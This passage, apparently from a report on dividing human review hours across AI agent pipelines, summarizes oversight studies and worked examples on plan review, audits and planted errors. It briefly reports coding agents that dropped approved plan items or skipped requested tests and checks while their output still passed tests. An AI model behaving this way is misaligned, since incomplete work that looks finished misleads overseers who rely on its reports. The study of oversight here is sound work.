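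The plan in the alarm task was already correct, so review was unnecessary, and letting people edit the plan lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Plan quality also fell on all three tasks that began with a sound plan. Most participants who could edit the plans edited at least one, perhaps because seeing an editing screen made them think something needed changing.

Participants were also poor at spotting bad plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust in the plan matched its quality only 3% to 27% of the time. He and colleagues think plausible-looking plans misled participants.

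Some of these findings won't apply to a research team, because the participants were crowd workers, not specialists, the agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the plans had a strict format that people could easily break. The study also had no group that reviewed only the finished result. Still, review at the specification stage can make good plans worse, and a reviewer can reduce that risk by writing down what is wrong before changing anything.

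Zhou and colleagues compared their scheduled checks with a single check at the end. Participants spent 38% less time on each intermediate check, because they had to consider only the latest steps. Shorter checks are an advantage of mid-run review that error counts don't measure, although participants had to check more often.

How people review the output matters too. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an agent had done its task properly after it finished. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who also had a view of the agent's workflow and compared sources, such as the original request and the output, were right in 11 of 13. People chose how thoroughly to check, so the careful ones may have been better at the task anyway. Still, the gap is large enough that the result of a comparison between early and late review could depend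 on whether the late reviewers opened the logs.

### Plan review in coding

The closest thing to a controlled trial in coding compares two ways of reviewing a plan. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two changes to a bookmarking application with a coding agent. For one change they used the agent's ordinary plan mode, and for the other Waypoint, which lets people comment on individual assumptions and add acceptance criteria. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help. They also made the changes 16 times without a reviewed plan.

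All 48 versions passed every test for the requested behavior. Planning sessions averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode, including the time agents spent revising. That adds up to about seven hours of planning, with no difference in test results between the two modes. The developers worked from tickets that already set out the requirements and exclusions in detail, so someone had done much of the specification work before the trial began.

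One version made from an ordinary plan passed all the tests even though the agent had stopped halfway, left out web and mobile changes that were in the plan the developer approved, and produced code that failed an automatic type check. Reviewing the plan couldn't have prevented this error, but anyone who opened the finished application would probably have noticed it.

Felder and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed the developers' own requests once they were in an approved plan. The agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint but only 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. Most of the neglected requests concerned tests and final checks. Such omissions are a problem if approving the plan makes people less careful later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some developers treat the plan as a faithful record of the work when they review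 the output. That assumption would have been wrong for 7 of the 18 requests in the ordinary mode.

*SPOQ* (2026) reports a more favorable result for early review. A team of coding agents produced more correct software when a person reviewed and refined its plan than when it planned on its own. Like the Waypoint trial, the study has no group in which a person spends the same time on the finished code.

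### Where the studies agree

Three of the studies include an earlier review, a later review and a combination of the two.

| Measure | No review | Earlier only | Later only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, of 10 (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 with three stops, 7 with six |
| Errors caught, of 40, by assumption (Dhaundiyal and colleagues) | 0 | 26 (midpoint) | 16 (final) | 40 (every stage) |
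| Everyday tasks done correctly (He and colleagues) | 54% | 47% (plan) | 53% (steps) | 56% |

Combining early and late review gave the best results in every row. No single row is strong evidence, but the cases behind them suggest that early and late review fix different problems. A late reviewer couldn't rescue topics that had produced no measurements, and people who only supervised the steps couldn't fix the currency plan. An early reviewer couldn't correct claims the agent hadn't yet written or an itinerary it hadn't yet chosen. HLER's results are consistent with this, since it had review gates at both ends and both kinds of failure became less common.

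Only Liu and colleagues gave the combination the same number of stops as the single reviews, and it led by two papers. In the other two studies, the combination also involved more reviewing, so some of its advantage could come from the extra effort.

The studies disagree about which single review is best. Early and late review tie on accepted papers, midpoint review beats final review in the health-evidence study, and supervising the steps beats editing the plan on everyday tasks. These differences probably come more from where the errors were than from review itself. All the material errors in the health-evidence study were visible by the midpoint, while half of the everyday tasks began with a sound plan that people could only make worse. A team's count of where its own errors occur is therefore a better guide to its pipeline than any of these rankings.

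Automatic checks contributed a good deal in several of the studies. Fixed code had the clearest effect in the HLER ablation. Elsewhere, a program detected the eight identical results, and a type check flagged the half-finished application. These last two checks worked but didn't stop anything. Making such checks binding probably takes less effort than adding another human gate.

None of the studies measured leverage. Felder and colleagues recorded planning time, but their tests found no failures to prevent. Zhou and colleagues recorded time but not the errors that people missed. Zhu and colleagues counted failures but did not record how long people spent at the gates. The other two pipeline studies replaced human reviewers, one with a script and the other with a set of assumptions.

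## Dividing a fixed number of review hours and testing the result

Without published figures for leverage, a team with limited review hours has to do the calculation with its own estimates and then test them.

### A worked example with invented figures

All figures in this example are invented. A team runs X-ray experiments in batches of n, and the runs in a batch share one specification. Each error counts as one misleading result.

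| Review point | Hours | Errors present | Share caught | Prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 per specification | Flaw in 20% of specifications, which spoils all n runs | 60% | 0.03n |
| Mid-run | 0.5 per run | Execution errors in 10% of runs | 50% | 0.1 |
| Output | 1 per paper | Write-up errors in 15% of papers | 50% | 0.075 |
| | | Execution errors in 10% | 30% | 0.03 |
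| | | Specification flaws in 20% | 10% | 0.02 |

The same hour of output review covers all three kinds of error, so it prevents 0.125 misleading results in total. Specification review prevents more only when there are at least five runs (0.03 × 5 = 0.15). This threshold depends heavily on how often specifications are flawed, and it rises to 15 runs if only 5% are.

Suppose the team has 20 hours for a batch of 20 runs. Without review, the batch would contain nine errors on average. Spending all 20 hours reviewing outputs prevents 2.5 of them. Spending four hours on the specification and 16 on outputs prevents 4.2. If the team moves ten of those 16 hours to mid-run checks, so that it looks at every run once, it prevents 4.0, which is practically the same.

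The average benefit of specification review hides wide variation between batches. In this example, the review prevents 20 misleading results in 12% of batches and none in the other 88%. A team that reviews ten specifications has a 28% chance of catching no flaws, and might then stop reviewing specifications even though it is the team's most productive kind of review.

### When one late catch saves the whole batch

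The example assumes that a reviewer who finds a specification flaw in one paper withdraws only that paper. In practice, the reviewer would probably check the other 19 and withdraw them too. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing the flaw in each paper, independently of the others, then a reviewer who reads all 20 will find it 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), which is better than the 60% for specification review.

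However, the chances of catching the flaw in each paper may not be independent. Twenty papers based on one specification will probably describe the same metric in the same reasonable-sounding way, and a reviewer who accepts that description in the first paper will accept it in the rest. If the flaw is equally well hidden in every paper, a reviewer who reads all 20 will find it only about 10% of the time.

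| Misleading results prevented in 20 hours | Independent catches | Every paper hides the flaw alike |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 hours on outputs | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Four hours on the specification, 16 on outputs | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Including specification review therefore does almost no harm if flaws are easy to catch late, and helps a lot if they aren't. The truth is probably between the two columns. For example, if half of all flaws have a 20% chance of being noticed in each paper and the other half are never noticed, the average is still 10% per paper, but reading 20 papers finds 49% of the flaws.

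A team can make late catches more independent by giving the papers to different people. It can also finish one or two runs and read those papers before starting the other 18. If there is a flaw, this saves computing time as well.

### Catch rates change as the hours add up

Suppose specification review follows the curve used earlier for papers, which levels off at 80% and reaches half of that after two hours. Reviewers then catch 60% of flaws in four hours, as in the example, but they catch 40% in the first two.

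| Time on the specification | Total share of flaws caught | Prevented per hour in that period, 5 runs | Prevented per hour in that period, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 1–2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hours 3–4 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hours 5–6 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Hours 7–8 | 75% | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The reviewer should spend each additional hour where it prevents the most. Since an hour on outputs prevents about 0.12, the reviewer should stop reviewing the specification after two hours when five runs share it and after six hours when 20 do. The threshold of five runs applies only to a fixed four-hour review. A two-hour review is already worthwhile for four runs.

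Output review has diminishing returns too. On the curve from the earlier example, a reviewer finds 80% as much in half an hour on a paper as in a full hour. The reviewer would therefore find more by reading 20 papers for half an hour each than ten for an hour each, unless understanding each experiment takes up most of the half hour.

Catch rates can also fall as a reviewer reads more papers. If the second eight of the 16 papers get only two-thirds as much attention as the first eight, the eight hours spent on them prevent about 0.6 misleading results. Spending those hours on 16 mid-run checks would prevent about 0.7. The difference is small, but it suggests that a tired reviewer may prevent more misleading results by switching to another kind of check.

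In the example, mid-run review only catches execution errors, but it can also help when an agent is stuck on a poor approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analyzed 1,338 attempts by agents to train language models for particular benchmarks. The agents changed their overall strategy between training runs only 2.1% of the time. When a person reviewed the plan in advance, the agent adopted the person's strategy and then kept to it. Telling the agent mid-run to switch to a named alternative produced higher scores than letting it continue on its own on all three benchmarks tested, by up to 17.44 points. Asking it to reconsider without naming an alternative had no effect.

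Each comparison branched off a single run, and the researchers chose both when to branch and which alternative to try, so the gains may be unusually large. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer misleading results. But a mid-run reviewer who knows another approach could stop an agent from declaring a task impossible, as one did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### One high-stakes result

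Suppose a hospital will choose between methods A and B based on one experiment. With n = 1, the specification review prevents only 0.03 misleading results per hour, but the reviewer soon runs out of useful things to do with a single paper. By the break-even rule, a low-leverage hour is still worth spending if a wrong answer would harm enough patients.

One review of each kind takes five and a half hours in total and reduces the expected number of errors from 0.45 to 0.18. After that, more time with the same materials adds little. The remaining hours should go to a new kind of check, such as having a second person repeat the analysis from the raw scans, or running a test on scans from another hospital.

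A long run may also be worth checking several times before it ends. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, worked out how to space a fixed number of checks. Their model assumes that an agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works unchecked, and that later checks take longer because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow over the run. The checks should be about evenly spaced if reading time doesn't increase, and should all come at the start if it increases very steeply.

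Luo and Ding tested this on tasks with ten stages and three checks. Web pages checked after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for pages checked after stages 7, 8 and 9. The late checks also required 2.4 times as much reading. For summaries of related research, earlier and later checks led to almost identical quality, but the later ones required about 60% more reading.

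Language models acted as the reviewers and judges in these tests, and the scores mostly measured whether the work matched what the user wanted. The tests are therefore a weak guide to preventing misleading results. A last check after stage 6 would miss any number that an agent misplaces while writing the paper. Luo and Ding suggest that it can make sense to reserve one check for the end and apply their rule to the others.

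### Many cheap experiments

In the curve above, n should count only the results that someone will believe and use. If 40 short experiments share a specification and the team will use all 40 results, the curve justifies spending eight hours reviewing that specification. If the team plans to follow up on only the eight most promising and ignore the rest, n is eight, and four hours is enough.

Choosing the most promising results also concentrates the errors. Suppose four of the 40 methods really work, and an execution error makes four others appear to work. Only 10% of the runs contain this error, but half of the eight promising results are wrong. Output review should therefore focus on the promising results, and the most useful check is often to run those methods again on new data.

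### A stream of routine pull requests

Each pull request usually has its own issue, so carefully reviewing one issue protects one change, but many pull requests share the same test suite, standing agent instructions and automatic checks. Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week and 2% contain a particular error. If someone spends four hours writing a check that always catches this error, the check would stop 20 errors in ten weeks, or five per hour of work.

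*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models this choice more generally. A review can correct the current output, give the reviewer practice and provide feedback that improves the AI for later cases. The review that corrects the most today may not improve the workflow the most. For a stream of similar changes, it makes sense to spend some hours on recurring errors, even when a more serious one-off change is waiting.

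If the team has 20 hours, an equal split gives each pull request 12 minutes. A better division might be:

- ten hours on the ten changes that affect payments or permissions
- four hours on new automatic checks
- four hours on eight of the other 90 changes, chosen at random
- two hours on testing the reviewers

The random sample matters because the team may be wrong about which changes are harmless.

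### Planting known errors

The catch rates in the worked example were guesses. A team can measure its own by planting errors in finished work and counting how many the reviewer reports. In an X-ray paper, someone could replace a score with one from another run, or alter the logs so that ten training patients also appear in the test set. Whoever plants the errors should keep a list of them and remove them all before anyone uses the work. Errors in code should be planted in a copy that nobody can merge.

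In the best-known test of this kind, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors on average. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026). If the reviewers in the worked example caught 30% of write-up errors instead of 50%, output review would prevent 0.095 misleading results per hour, and specification review would prevent more per hour starting at four runs instead of five.

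Airports routinely plant errors for screeners to find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' belongings. Screeners at the airport studied found 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum have to retrain.

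The 88% may be too high, because some of the planted images looked fake. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample, and by their ratings 34% had a visible defect or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with bags.

A research team can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that its own agents have made before. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on checking computer proofs, describes similar experiments in software research, in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 real past defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them.

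Planting errors can also make reviewers better at finding rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the session also included 50 displays with a planted T and feedback on each answer. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. If a team plants only misplaced numbers, reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing an unfair baseline. The team should therefore vary what it plants, and shouldn't assume that the measured catch rate will last once planting stops.

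Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 15 of 30 planted errors along with 20 real ones, there were probably about 40 real errors, so about 20 remain. This works only if the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

### Auditing a random sample in depth

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought of. An audit can find others. The auditor picks approved outputs at random, spends perhaps half a day on each with the full logs, and reruns part of the analysis.

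If a team audits 30 approved outputs and finds that three are misleading, the best estimate is that 10% of all approved outputs are misleading, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 27%. If each audit takes four hours, all 30 take 120 hours. A team that reserves two of its 20 weekly review hours for audits would need more than a year to complete them.

When a team produces several kinds of output, it also has to decide how many of each to audit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) applies a survey-sampling rule that makes the number of human checks proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the importance of the task, A is the uncertainty that remains after using the AI's answer, and c is the cost of one human check. If one kind of output is four times as important as another and otherwise the same, it gets twice as many audits. The rule is designed to produce accurate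 estimates, so it suits audits better than reviews meant to catch errors. A team that doesn't know A at first can estimate it from early audits and adjust the allocation.

Random audits could also change how people work. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 laboratories in which the most productive were the most likely to be copied. Without audits, quality collapsed in nearly every simulation. Auditing about 2% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of simulations, and audits cut false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. Most of the benefit came from audited laboratories and their close contacts taking more care afterwards, which the simulation assumed would happen. Reviewers might also take more care if they know that someone may audit their approvals. An agent might not, so people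 have to use the audit's findings to correct the specification or the software.

Audits can show whether one division of hours works better than another, but only with a lot of data. If 20% of the results that pass review are misleading under one division and 10% under another, a team needs about 200 audited results from each to detect the difference reliably. It needs more if many of the results share a specification. Most teams will instead have to measure catch rates and error rates separately and redo the calculation.

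A team that uses past runs to pick the best of several review arrangements should also test its choice on new runs. *READY or Not* (2026) includes this step in its procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent. The procedure is to select the cheapest form of oversight that meets the reliability requirements, freeze it, and evaluate it on held-out cases.

The review may also add nothing. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi, 2026) argues that a team should keep a combined human-AI workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the agent alone. A running workflow doesn't show what either would have done alone, so Khosravi proposes replaying randomly chosen tasks with only the person or only the agent. In a reanalysis of six clinical settings, no combined workflow beat both alternatives, but a combined workflow did beat both on a coding benchmark. A team reviewing research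 can easily compare its workflow with the agent alone by having an auditor examine both the agent's original drafts and the reviewed versions.

### Two independent reviewers

Two people who review the same work independently can estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. As in the earlier estimate of a catch rate, the overlap suggests that the second person finds about half of all errors (6 of the first person's 12). Since the second person found 10, about 20 exist:

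total errors ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. With numbers this small, the total could easily be anywhere from 16 to 25, even if all the assumptions hold.

The more serious problem is that the estimate is usually too low, because the method assumes that one person finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from public health. When the authorities hear about a death at work, the doctor who certifies it probably does too. The same deaths then appear in both registers, and this large overlap makes the estimate of missing cases too low.

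Reviewers have a similar problem even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose a batch of papers contains 10 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 75% of the time, and 35 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, about 6 of which the other also finds. The formula again gives a total of about 20, with four unfound, but there are actually 45 errors, with 29 unfound. Errors that neither reviewer can see, such as a flaw in a metric they both helped to choose, make the estimate even less accurate.

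A team can't detect this problem from two reviewers' counts. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. For a research team, the third source could be an AI auditor with access to the logs or a specialist from another group. Planted errors also help, since the team knows how many it planted.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If two of the second reviewer's ten findings turn out not to be errors, the estimated total drops from 20 to 16 (12 × 8 / 6). The team should therefore confirm each finding before counting it.

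Reviewing everything twice may not be worth the time. In literature screening, where people decide which studies belong in a systematic review, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites earlier work in which a single screener missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). A team can have a second person review a small sample first, then extend double review to the kinds of work where that person finds many errors the first reviewer missed.

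### Checking whether reviewers are still reviewing

In their August 2026 survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues argue that human oversight is another stage of verification, so a team has to show that it works, as it would for any other stage. A person's approval is often presented as a safeguard with no description of what the person checks or how accurate they are. If the record contains only "accepted" or "rejected", nobody can tell whether the person who approved the work checked it carefully.

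The survey also stresses that reviewers must see the part of the work where errors occur. In one experiment it describes, a coding agent got human feedback based only on the visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the faults were in the code's logic and many different faults could produce the same output. Feedback became effective once reviewers could also see the code.

Much of the survey's evidence on trust comes from studies of people using AI advice, not from research pipelines, but its main argument doesn't depend on those studies. Every calculation in this section requires the reviewer's catch rate, which is unknown until the reviewer is tested. Testing with planted errors largely avoids an endless chain of auditors checking other auditors, because the right answers are known in advance.

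A useful review record briefly lists which files the reviewer opened, which claims they traced to the logs, what they left unchecked and how long the review took. An auditor can then compare the record with the actual errors in the work. The team should also count how often reviewers reject sound work.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes in reviewers' behavior between tests. Most of the signs below come from their list, but each can have a harmless explanation.

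| Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals take seconds | The change is trivial |
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer now knows the code better |
| Complex work takes no longer to review than simple work | Automatic checks cover most of the complex part |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less often | The agent has improved |
| Nobody asks for more evidence, even when the stakes are high | The agent now supplies that evidence from the start |
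| Reviewers miss planted errors | The planted errors were unusually hard |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then work to improve the measure instead of the review. For example, a reviewer who has to spend ten minutes on each pull request can leave the page open, and one who has to comment can point out a typo. When a reviewer shows a warning sign, the team can learn more by auditing a few of their recent approvals than by setting a minimum review time.
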